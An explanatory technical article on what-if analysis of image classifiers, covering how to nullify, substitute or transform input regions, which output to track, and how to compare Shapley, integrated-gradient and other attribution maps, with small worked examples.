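# What-if analysis of neural networks: changing part of an input and comparing the interpretation before and after

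## What is changed and what is compared

What-if analysis tests a neural network on a single input. A person changes one part of the input, runs the network again, and compares the interpretation of its prediction before and after the change. An interpretation here means an account of which parts of the input a prediction rests on, such as a heat map laid over a photograph. The comparison is meant to find out how sensitive the network is to the changed part and how robust it is when that part is disturbed.

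*i-Algebra* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) defined what-if analysis in this form and listed three ways of changing the input. Nullification replaces a region of the input with a baseline, a value that stands for absence. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, for example, it could replace the ball with black. Substitution fills the region with material from another input, such as grass from a different photograph. Transformation keeps the material and scales, rotates or shifts it. A region can also be a word in a sentence or a column in a table.

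### Scores and probabilities

A classifier is a function f that assigns an input x to one of a fixed set of classes. The network first computes one number per class, called the class score or logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

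Suppose the scores are 5 for "dog", 3 for "ball" and 1 for "cat", which give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If a modification raises only the score for "ball", to 5, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.495 even though its score has not changed. Anyone who runs a what-if test therefore has to choose a tracked output at the start, meaning the single number to follow, and know whether it is a score or a probability.

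In the formulas below, f(x) stands for that number. Zhang and colleagues introduce f as a function that returns a class, but their formulas subtract one value of f from another, which makes sense only for numbers. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explicitly define f for a classification problem as the score of one class.

### Attribution maps

The interpretation in a what-if test is usually an attribution map, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the tracked output. Zhang and colleagues write it as m = g(x; f), where g is the method that produces the map and m[i] is the entry for feature i. For images, the features are pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 of them, as Abhishek and Kamath (2022) point out in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, so people mostly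 view the map as a heat map.

Four families of method come up throughout the literature:

- A gradient method takes the slope of the tracked output with respect to each feature, that is, how fast the output would move if that feature alone moved slightly.
- Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's distance from its baseline value by the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input.
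- LIME greys out random selections of image patches, records the network's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original; the fitted weights are the map.
- A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which the features can be added to the baseline.

These methods can disagree about the same network and the same input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At the input x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient method assigns the feature an attribution of zero, even though resetting it to the baseline of 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along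 the path from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

LIME has limitations of a different kind. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No pattern of present and absent patches can express that rule, because the tone is in every patch.

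### The Shapley value with a baseline

Zhang and colleagues build their framework from small operations, which they call operators. The basic one, the identity operator, returns the ordinary attribution map of an input. They allow any method to produce it and illustrate it with Shapley values. Let x have d features and let x̄ be the baseline input, for example all zeros. For a set of features I_k containing k members, let x_{I_k} be the hybrid input that takes its values from x for the features in the set and from x̄ for all the others. The attribution of feature i is then

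$$[\phi(x)]_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\mathbb{E}_{I_k}\left[f(x_{I_k\cup\{i\}})-f(x_{I_k})\right]$$

The difference in square brackets is the change in the tracked output when feature i switches from its baseline value to its real value while k other features already have their real values. E denotes the average of that difference over all sets of k features that exclude i. The sum runs over every k from 0 to d − 1, and the factor 1/d gives each k the same weight. The weights are equal because feature i is equally likely to be in any position in a random order of the d features.

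Sundararajan and Najmi call this form Baseline Shapley and list two properties that matter for a what-if test. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x̄), the difference between the function's outputs for the input and the baseline, and a feature that the function never uses gets exactly zero. The second property depends on how absent features are filled in. A fixed baseline is one option, and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists random, conditional and causal ways of drawing the missing values. Sundararajan and Najmi tried the conditional version on a linear model of diabetes progression that did not use seven of the ten features, and those seven still received non-zero attributions.

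Computing the formula in full takes a great deal of computation. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, so in practice people sample orders. Sundararajan and colleagues say that a single order takes one call to the network per feature, while integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 calls in total.

Their comparison of the two methods uses the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). If x₁ changes from its baseline value first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes too, so x₂ gets credit for the whole gain of 1. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of ½. Integrated gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input and only its slope counts. Sundararajan and colleagues call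 a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. In a before-and-after comparison, the method, its baseline and the tracked output have to stay the same on both sides, or the maps will differ for reasons unrelated to the modification.

### Keeping a window and removing it

A second operator in i-Algebra, projection, lets the user zoom in on a window w. It uses the same formula, except that the sets I_k contain only features inside the window, |w| replaces d, and every feature outside the window gets an attribution of zero.

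$$[\Pi_w(x)]_i = \frac{1}{|w|}\sum_{k=0}^{|w|-1}\mathbb{E}_{I_k}\left[f(x_{I_k\cup\{i\}})-f(x_{I_k})\right]\quad\text{for } i\in w$$

Everything outside the window stays at its baseline value. The result is the same map that the identity operator would return for a copy of x with its surroundings nullified, because a feature already at its baseline value adds nothing, regardless of the order in which features are added. Comparing an ordinary map with a projected one is therefore a what-if test that nullifies everything except the window. Zhang and colleagues also make this connection, describing projection as essential for what-if analysis.

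They nevertheless distinguish what-if analysis from what they call drill-down analysis, in which the user applies projection, or moves through the layers of the network, to see how it arrives at a classification. Both help to gauge how a part of the input affects the prediction. Drill-down studies the decision boundary within the space that the window's features span; what-if analysis studies the window's overall contribution to the prediction. (The preprint draws this contrast. The version of Zhang and colleagues in the AAAI conference proceedings has the same definitions but omits the sentence.)

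The paper gives no formula for "overall contribution". The simplest reading is the drop in the tracked output when only the window is nullified. Under that reading, keeping a window and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions. Two small functions illustrate this. In both, the window is the single feature x₁ and the baseline is zero.

| Function and input | Output with only x₁ kept | Drop when only x₁ is removed | Shapley value of x₁ |
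|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | ½ |

With min, the feature has no effect alone but is necessary when the other feature is present. With max, it is sufficient alone, but removing it changes nothing if the other feature remains. For example, one of two dogs in a photograph may be enough for the label "dog", yet hiding it doesn't change the label because the other dog is still visible. The Shapley value is the same in both rows because it averages the feature's effect alone and its effect alongside the other feature. A zero in a removal test is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores a region, unless someone has also tested the region on its own.

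### From occlusion maps to compared interpretations

Researchers were altering inputs to probe neural networks well before i-Algebra. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and made occlusion maps, which show the probability of the correct class and the most probable label for each position of the square. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian but not the ball beside it, the label switched to "tennis ball". They also shifted, scaled and rotated whole images and tracked the probability of the true label. A later survey, *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), also describes perturbation methods in general as comparing the network's output for an input with its output for a modified copy.

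Zeiler and Fergus recorded the network's outputs and the activity of one feature map, a grid of internal responses, in its fifth layer. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) accordingly includes changes in intermediate layers among the things that such methods measure. The two records sometimes differed. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to the text on the bodywork, while the predicted probability depended most on the wheel.

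*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) later showed that many explanation methods use the same operation. It describes 26 methods, including LIME and Shapley-based ones, by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Most of these methods remove features internally, and their end product is an attribution map. i-Algebra added a step in which the user first modifies the input, then computes a map for each version and compares the maps. Its user studies do not test that step itself, so most of the evidence on how well it works comes from research with other aims.

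### A changed output, a changed map, and a fault

The tracked output and the interpretation can change independently. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), reversing the input from (1, 3) to (3, 1) leaves the output at 1. Whether the interpretation changes depends on the method used. The integrated gradients map changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while the Shapley map stays at (½, ½).

When the output changes, some attribution maps must change too. Shapley values and integrated gradients both add up to f(x) − f(x̄), so with a fixed baseline the total of the map must rise or fall by exactly as much as the tracked output. The pattern of the values can still stay the same. Zhang and colleagues used an attack called ADV² that alters an image so that the network misclassifies it, while the attribution map stays close to that of the unaltered image.

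A network should be sensitive to evidence and robust to what is irrelevant. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when a grey square covers the dog, the network is responding as it should. The same fall would be a fault if the square covered only a date stamp in the corner. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines this distinction precisely using an oracle, in practice a human judge. A change to the input is "semantic" if it would change the judge's label and "nuisance" if it would not.

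| | The judge's label stays | The judge's label changes |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label stays | Robust, as it should be | Too invariant |
| The network's label changes | Too sensitive | Sensitive, as it should be, provided the new label is right |

People overlook the top right cell because a test that leaves the output unchanged looks like a success. Jacobsen and colleagues built images that visibly showed quite different classes, yet a network gave them identical probabilities across all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered 20 pixels of a handwritten "3" to make it a "5", and overly invariant networks still labelled it "3". They also examined a network that was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of the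 test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time. The guarantee still held, but it required the network to keep the original label even when the alterations had changed which digit the image showed. The researchers made these images to expose the failure, so 12% is not an estimate of what an ordinary what-if test would find, but they also found that disagreement with human labellers grew as networks became more robust to small perturbations.

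A judge is still needed because the size of a modification doesn't show whether the correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same numerical size to the original photograph. The bird is still plainly visible in the noisy version. After nullification, a judge who sees a black rectangle in place of the object may have no label to give. Tramèr and colleagues include a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label. A lower probability for such an input is hardly an error, and the useful question is whether the region should have mattered. The person running the test has to answer that from knowledge of the task, preferably before seeing the result.

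Even when the interpretation changes in a way that is clearly wrong, the network may not be the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test of attribution methods they could think of failed to distinguish among three possible causes: a faulty network, a faulty attribution method, and an artefact of altering the data, where the score drops only because the training data contained nothing like the altered image.

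## The procedure, worked through on a small function

Because a changed map can have several causes, the person running a what-if test should settle its details before looking at any result. Zhang and colleagues define what-if analysis in a few lines and leave those details to the user. A workable order is:

1. State the question so that a result could answer it with "no", for example "Does the network need the ball to label this photograph 'dog'?"
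2. Fix the tracked output.
3. Choose the region.
4. Choose the modification, down to the exact replacement value, source image or angle.
5. Fix the interpretation method and its settings, including the baseline and any random seed.
6. Compute the output and the map for the original input, then for the modified one.
7. Run controls, such as making the same modification to a region of equal size elsewhere.
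8. Conclude, and limit the conclusion to the network, input and modification in the test.

The wording of the question largely determines which modification to use. Nullification suits questions about whether the network needs a region at all, substitution suits those about whether different content would work as well, and transformation suits those about position, size or angle. The wording leaves more choice about which output to track and which region to modify.

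### Which number to track

Users of a classifier usually see a probability, which reflects how a class scores relative to the others. Its weakness is that it saturates near 0 and 1. If a network gives two classes scores of 10 and 0, the probability of the first is 0.99995, and a modification that lowers the higher score by 4 reduces the probability only to 0.9975. If the scores had been 2 and 0, the same drop of 4 would have reduced the probability from 0.88 to 0.12.

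Gradient maps have this problem too. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the slope of a class's probability y with respect to its own score is y(1 − y). At a probability of 0.99995, the slope is about 0.00005, so the map almost vanishes.

A logit does not saturate, but it can change when the probabilities do not, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities the same. Lerma and Lucas point out that two networks can therefore give identical probabilities around an input and still have very different logit maps. A logit can also respond to evidence for several classes at once. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the example of a photograph of a locomotive and a passenger car. Both vehicles contribute positively in a map of the "passenger car" logit, but the locomotive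 contributes negatively in a map of a quantity that compares this class with its rivals, because a locomotive is evidence for the class "locomotive".

The log-odds of a class, log(p/(1 − p)), avoid both problems. They equal the class's score minus a combined score for all its rivals, so a shift common to every class cancels out, and they do not flatten as p approaches 1. In the earlier dog-and-ball example, raising the score for "ball" from 3 to 5 lowers the log-odds of "dog" from 1.87 to −0.02, although the score for "dog" stays at 5. If the question is about one particular rival, the difference between the two classes' scores is a more direct measure. In the same example, this difference falls from 2 to 0. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses it to explain why a network ranks one class above another.

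Published advice conflicts on whether to use probabilities or logits. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for methods whose gradients tend to vanish, such as Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) made the opposite choice, using probabilities for Grad-CAM and its relatives and logits for gradient and integration-based methods. It also found that the maps produced from probabilities and logits differ less as the number of classes grows. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports probabilities specifically for explaining why the network chose one class over the others.

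The choice should therefore depend on the question rather than habit. A network computes the logits and probabilities in the same pass, so recording them all adds almost no computation, even if the test compares maps for only one. Covert and colleagues list further options, including the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The loss is useful for testing whether a region makes the prediction more accurate, but it requires the true label.

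Whichever number is used, the map must explain the same class before and after the modification. If the label changes from "dog" to "tennis ball" and the software redraws the map for the new top class, the two maps explain different things. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) show how much an explanation can depend on the chosen output. They searched for the few pixels that preserve that output. They changed only the output, using a class probability, a summary vector for the whole image, or the vectors for its individual patches, and the search picked out different pixels each time.

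### Choosing a region by hand

The question often specifies the region, such as the ball or the date stamp. If it doesn't, the usual options are grid squares or segments that follow the contents of the image.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. The patches are all the same size, so their effects are easy to compare and a matching control region is easy to find. But the grid lines don't follow the outlines of objects, so one patch may contain half a wheel and some road. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) instead uses superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels formed by an algorithm called SLIC. Superpixels are easier to name and reason about, but they differ in size, and the outline of a blanked one may still reveal what the object is.

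Region size involves a similar compromise. A small region ties an effect to a definite place, but removing it may change nothing if the surrounding pixels carry the same information. Removing a large region takes out more of that duplicate information. However, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) note in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that larger modifications have larger effects on average, whatever they cover. A fall in the output after blanking half the picture therefore means little without a control of the same size.

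Testing regions one at a time takes only 49 altered images for 49 patches, whereas testing every combination of patches would take 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion. However, single removals miss any effect that depends on two regions together. A practical compromise is to pick the few regions relevant to the question and test each one alone, then in pairs.

### Letting a search choose the region

Instead of choosing a region, one can have an algorithm look for the region that matters most. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave each pixel a mask value m between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). Deleting a pixel meant blurring it, replacing it with a constant colour or replacing it with noise. If x_m stands for the image after masking, their "deletion game" looks for

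$$m^*=\arg\min_{m}\ \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f(x_m)$$

The term f(x_m) is the tracked output, here the probability of the target class, and the search tries to make it small. The other term adds up how much of the image the mask deletes, and λ controls how strongly deletion is penalized. Their "preservation game" instead looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the output high. The search follows the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the mask, for 300 steps by default. Because all the mask values change together, the search can find regions that matter only in combination, which a square sliding across the image would miss.

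An unconstrained search also finds masks that disturb the network without removing the evidence. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it added sharp artefacts to the sky and left unchanged the pole that the network was supposed to recognise. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search, computed it at a low resolution of 28 by 28, and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values. To check the resulting masks, they simplified them and applied them to 5,000 images with blur, constant colour and noise. The probability fell quickly under all three, although the search had used only blur.

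They also checked some results by hand. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, not the jar of sauce. Blurring a box around each confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the network, possibly because the training photographs for that class contained more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, a different attribution method had highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the mask found by the search lowered it sharply.

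The weak point of this formulation is λ. A probability and an area have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and nothing says which one is right. Fong and colleagues removed the trade-off by fixing the area a in advance:

$$m_a=\arg\max_{m:\ \mathrm{area}(m)=a} f(x_m),\qquad a^*=\min\{a: f(x_{m_a})\ge f_0\}$$

For each area, the search finds the mask that keeps the tracked output as high as possible when everything outside it is blurred. It then takes the smallest area whose output reaches a threshold f₀. The mask at that area is called an extremal perturbation. In the experiments, f₀ was the score of the unmodified image, the tracked output was the logit, and the areas were 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. To hold the area fixed, the algorithm sorts the mask values and penalises any difference from a list with the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones.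 For a mask of ten pixels and an area of 20%, that list is eight zeros followed by two ones.

If the search has found the best mask of each size, no smaller region can reach the threshold. A single manual test can't show this because it covers only one mask. The conclusion holds only for smooth masks and for blur as the replacement. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

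Fong and colleagues also tested whether, below a*, a larger area always gives at least as high a score. It did in 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. Images with an a* of 5% or 10% inflate this figure, because they have no two smaller areas to compare and so pass automatically. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives a counterexample. A small set of pixels from a photograph was enough for the label "ladybug", and so was the whole photograph, but adding 20 more pixels to the small set changed the label to "adolescent newt". A sufficient region can therefore stop being sufficient when a little more of the image is added.

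In related work, Trędowicz and colleagues let the search adjust the mask's area. They fill the deleted pixels with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph, so that coarse colours and textures are less likely to keep the output high. This design reintroduces a weight on the area, which they keep at 2.0 unless they state otherwise.

A search can find which part of the input matters most, but it is a poor way to test whether a particular part matters, since it may settle on a different one. The search also selects for a large effect, so the region it finds should be expected to have a larger effect than a randomly placed control region. A better check is to test the region with a replacement that the search never used, as Fong and Vedaldi did.

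### An example small enough to check by hand

The rest of the procedure is easiest to follow on a function with three features:

$$f(x)=x_1+2x_1x_2+x_3,\qquad x=(1,1,2),\qquad \bar{x}=(0,0,0)$$

The features x₁ and x₃ each add to the output by themselves, while x₂ has an effect only when x₁ is present. The output is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Suppose we want to know how much the output depends on x₂, and whether x₂ acts through other features. The tracked output is f itself, the region is x₂, the modification is nullification, which sets x₂ to 0, and the interpretation is a Shapley map with baseline 0.

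Three features can go from baseline to real value in six orders, and what matters is whether x₁ comes before x₂.

| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds | x₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ before x₂ (three orders) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ before x₁ (three orders) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The map is (2, 1, 2), which adds up to 5 as it should. The product 2x₁x₂ equals 2 here, and the Shapley value splits it equally between x₁ and x₂.

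The same table shows why the method's settings matter. Software that sampled only one of these orders could return (1, 2, 2) on one run and (3, 0, 2) on the next for the same input. Someone who ran it once before the modification and once after could mistake that difference for an effect of the modification. Using the same orders before and after removes some of the noise, and computing the map of the unmodified input twice shows how much noise there is.

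Now the modifications:

| Modification | Input | Output | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1, 2) |
| Nullify x₂ | (1, 0, 2) | 3 | (1, 0, 2) |
| Nullify x₃, as a control | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Substitute x₂ = −1 | (1, −1, 2) | 1 | (0, −1, 2) |
| Shift every value one place to the right | (2, 1, 1) | 7 | (4, 2, 1) |
| Replace x₂ with a "typical" value of 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1, 2) |

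Nullifying x₂ lowers the output by 2, although x₂'s attribution in the original map was only 1. The other 1 comes from x₁, whose attribution drops from 2 to 1 because it no longer interacts with x₂. The entry for x₂ falls to zero, as it must for a feature at its baseline value, so the informative entries are those outside the modified region.

The maps distinguish x₂ from x₃, which look equally important and equally independent if we consider only the output. Nullifying x₃, the control, also takes the output from 5 to 3, but it leaves the map entries for x₁ and x₂ unchanged because x₃ acts alone. The output depends on x₂ entirely through x₁.

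A gradient map would have been different, with values of (3, 2, 1) for the original input and (1, 2, 1) after x₂ is set to zero. The value for x₁ falls, but the value for x₂ stays at 2, because the gradient measures how the output would respond to a further change in x₂ rather than what x₂ contributes now. Integrated gradients agrees with the Shapley map on this function.

### Substitution, shifting and a replacement that does nothing

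Substituting −1 for x₂ lowers the output by 4, twice as much as nullification. Half of that fall comes from removing the old value and half from the new value, which itself lowers the output. The zero for x₁ in the new map is misleading by itself because it averages two opposite effects. x₁ adds 1 before x₂ is included and subtracts 1 afterwards. In the modified input, resetting x₁ to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2.

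Shifting the values one place to the right, with the last moving to the front, changes the map to (4, 2, 1). If the map had merely moved with the values, it would be (2, 2, 1). The value 2 is now in the first position, where the function multiplies it by x₂. We could tell without computing the map that it would not simply move, because (2, 2, 1) adds up to 5 and the output is now 7. The mismatch is correct here, since the function was never meant to treat its three positions alike. It might be a fault in an image classifier that is supposed to recognise an object wherever it appears.

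The result of nullifying a feature depends on the replacement value. Replacing x₂ with 1 changes neither the output nor the map, since x₂ was already 1, whereas replacing it with 0 lowers the output by 2. The first result would look like proof that x₂ has no influence. This could easily happen with real data if someone uses a column's average as the neutral value and the input happens to have that value. The choice of baseline for the map can also make x₂ appear to have no influence. With (0, 1, 0) as the baseline, the map of the original input is (3, 0, 2), and x₁ receives the whole value of the product.

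### Regions that need each other

Nullifying features separately and then together measures their interaction without any map. Nullifying x₁ alone reduces the output by 3, to 2. Nullifying x₂ alone reduces it by 2. If the two features were independent, nullifying both would reduce the output by 5, but it falls by only 3, to 2. The difference of 2 is the value of the product, which the separate tests count twice because it disappears entirely when either feature is nullified.

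The same function shows why the deletion and preservation games can choose different regions. If a search may keep only one feature, the best choice is x₃, which gives an output of 2, compared with 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If it may delete only one feature, the best choice is x₁, which lowers the output to 2, whereas deleting x₂ or x₃ leaves 3. Both choices are correct, because preservation measures what a feature produces alone and deletion measures what the output loses without it. In photographs, the chosen regions also tend to differ in size. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion generally gave sparser explanations, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it.

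### Regions that can replace each other

The opposite case occurs when inputs are redundant. For the earlier function max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), removing x₁ leaves the output at 1 but changes the Shapley map from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), because the whole output is now attributed to x₂.

The output alone doesn't distinguish max(x₁, x₂) from f = x₂, which ignores x₁ and also gives 1 before and after the change. The interpretations do differ: the map of f = x₂ is (0, 1) both times, while the map of max(x₁, x₂) shifts half a point of credit to x₂. The main reason to compare interpretations as well as outputs is that a network can switch to other evidence while its output stays the same. With only two features, any credit x₁ loses must go to x₂, because the map must still add up to 1. In a photograph with dozens of regions, the comparison can also show which region takes over. Deciding how much change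 is enough to count requires a proper similarity measure.

Redundancy is common in real images. Shitole and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence, with everything else black or heavily blurred. For about 80% of the images in the ImageNet validation set, ten of the 49 patches or fewer were enough. One photograph of a goldfinch had three quite different regions that each produced a confident "goldfinch", some of them in places where ordinary attribution maps showed little. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) puts the share of images with more than one sufficient region at about 30%, if two regions may have one patch in common. When they may not share any, the breakdown from the widest search by Shitole and colleagues comes to about 18%. (Their paper also gives averages of roughly two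 and five regions per image, but these do not fit its own breakdown, so the percentages are the safer figures.)

If nullifying one region does not change the output, the next step is to find the region the attribution moved to and nullify it as well. In the small example, nullifying x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the output at 1, but nullifying both lowers it to 0. If a real network's output behaves the same way, and nullifying a control pair of the same total size does not change it, then each of the two regions could substitute for the other.

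## Deciding whether the interpretation has changed

Two attribution maps of the same photograph rarely match exactly, so a what-if test needs a measure of how much they differ and a threshold above which the difference counts as a change. Comparing heat maps by eye is unreliable because the colours depend on how the software scales each map.

### Five ways to compare two maps

Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers and compares the proportions between the entries. For maps a and b it is

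$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity between two attribution maps is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when they highlight entirely different features. Large entries dominate the result.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each attribution with its rank and correlates the ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Each of the thousands of pixels with attributions near zero counts as much as each of the few important ones, although noise alone may determine the order of those near zero. The result also depends on whether the attributions keep their signs. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) compared maps of a trained network with maps of a copy whose last layer they had randomised. With signed attributions, the rank correlations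 for five methods lay between 0.10 and 0.18. With absolute values, four of the five rose to about 0.6, which makes the maps of the trained and randomised networks look fairly similar.

Top-k overlap compares the lists of the k features with the highest attributions before and after the change. The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. It ignores features below the cut-off and counts a shift to a neighbouring patch the same as a shift across the image.

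Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from image quality assessment. It compares two images one small window at a time, by average value, contrast and pattern, and then averages the windows' scores. It takes position into account, but windows that are blank in both maps score 1. If 90% of the windows are blank in both and the rest score 0, the average is still 0.9.

Attribution mass is the share of the total attribution that falls inside a region, such as a box around the dog. It is easy to explain, but it stays the same when attribution only moves around within the box, and it can rise just because attribution elsewhere has fallen.

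An invented map of five regions, (10, 4, 3, 2, 1), shows how far the measures can disagree:

| What happens to the map | New map | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Share of first region (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value halves | (5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Only the first value halves | (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| The last four values reverse | (10, 1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.92 | 0 | 1/3 | 50% |

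No column shows the first change. The Euclidean distance between the maps (the square root of the summed squared differences) does, so it is worth reporting alongside a measure of pattern. For checking whether the network still relies on the dog, the mass inside the dog's outline is a more direct measure than a correlation over every pixel. After a shift or rotation, the maps must be lined up before any of these numbers mean much.

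### Leaving out the modified region

A Shapley map assigns zero to any feature at its baseline value, whatever the network does, so the entry for a nullified feature gives no information about the network. Integrated gradients also assigns zero, because it multiplies by the feature's distance from the baseline.

This requires the replacement value to be the map's own baseline, so it fails if the test blurs a region while the map uses a black baseline. It can also fail if the attribution method averages over many reference values or conditions on the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list these alternatives and say the choice among them is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

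Counting a nullified feature's automatic zero as a change can reverse a conclusion. In the three-feature example of the previous section, nullifying x₂ changed the map from (2, 1, 2) to (1, 0, 2). The cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.89, or 0.95 without x₂. Nullifying the control, x₃, changed the map to (2, 1, 0), which gives a similarity of 0.75, or exactly 1 without x₃, because the other two attributions did not change. When whole maps are compared, the control appears to disturb the interpretation more than x₂ does, but only because the attribution of x₃ had to be zero.

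The attributions outside the region are also constrained. Let A be the region's attribution in the original map and D the drop in the tracked output. With Shapley values or integrated gradients, the map's total falls by D and the region's attribution goes from A to zero, so the total outside the region changes by A − D. If the region is x₂, this change is 1 − 2 = −1, which is the amount x₁ lost. If two features can replace each other, as in max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), removing one changes the other's attribution by ½ − 0 = +½.

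If a region with a positive attribution turns out not to affect the output, the rest of the map has to gain the attribution that region had. The map is therefore expected to change, and the new information is which parts of it gained the attribution.

### The noise floor and control regions

Methods that draw random samples, such as LIME and most Shapley software, can give different results for the same input. Running the method repeatedly on the unmodified input shows how much the results vary (the noise floor). A before-and-after difference within that range is not evidence that changing the input had an effect.

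Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, examined how much of a ranking stays the same across such reruns. They took 50 rows from each of four datasets, including one on heart disease, and explained every row 50 times with each method. The methods were LIME, SHAP (a family of Shapley approximations) and DiCE, which works from altered rows that would receive a different prediction. For each pair of features, they measured the distance between the two distributions of attributions, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If the attributions follow bell curves of equal width, the distance is 0.55 when their averages are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 when they are two apart. They call a ranking k-stable if its top k features are all separated by at least a chosen distance.

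SHAP's attributions for a random forest were practically identical from run to run on two of the datasets. On a third, purely random attributions were at least as stable as DiCE's for 82% of the rows. All the models were classical, such as random forests and support vector machines, so these figures are weak evidence about image networks. The procedure can still be applied to image networks, and it gives a reason for choosing a particular k. If only the top three places stay the same across reruns, an overlap of the top five partly measures noise.

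Rerunning a method shows how much its own results vary, but different methods usually disagree by more than that. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between different methods' maps of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Plain gradients and integrated gradients involve no sampling, so their noise floor is zero and any difference exceeds it. For these methods especially, the tester also needs to compare the result with control regions.

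A photograph is divided into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, numbered row by row, and we nullify patch 25 in the centre. Among the other 48 patches, the five with the highest attributions are {2, 5, 6, 9, 10} before the modification and {5, 6, 9, 13, 14} after it. Three patches are on both lists and seven are on at least one, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Two random lists would share about half a patch on average, so the maps are still clearly related. But if ten reruns on the original photograph never gave an overlap below 4/6, the modification has changed the map by more than sampling noise.

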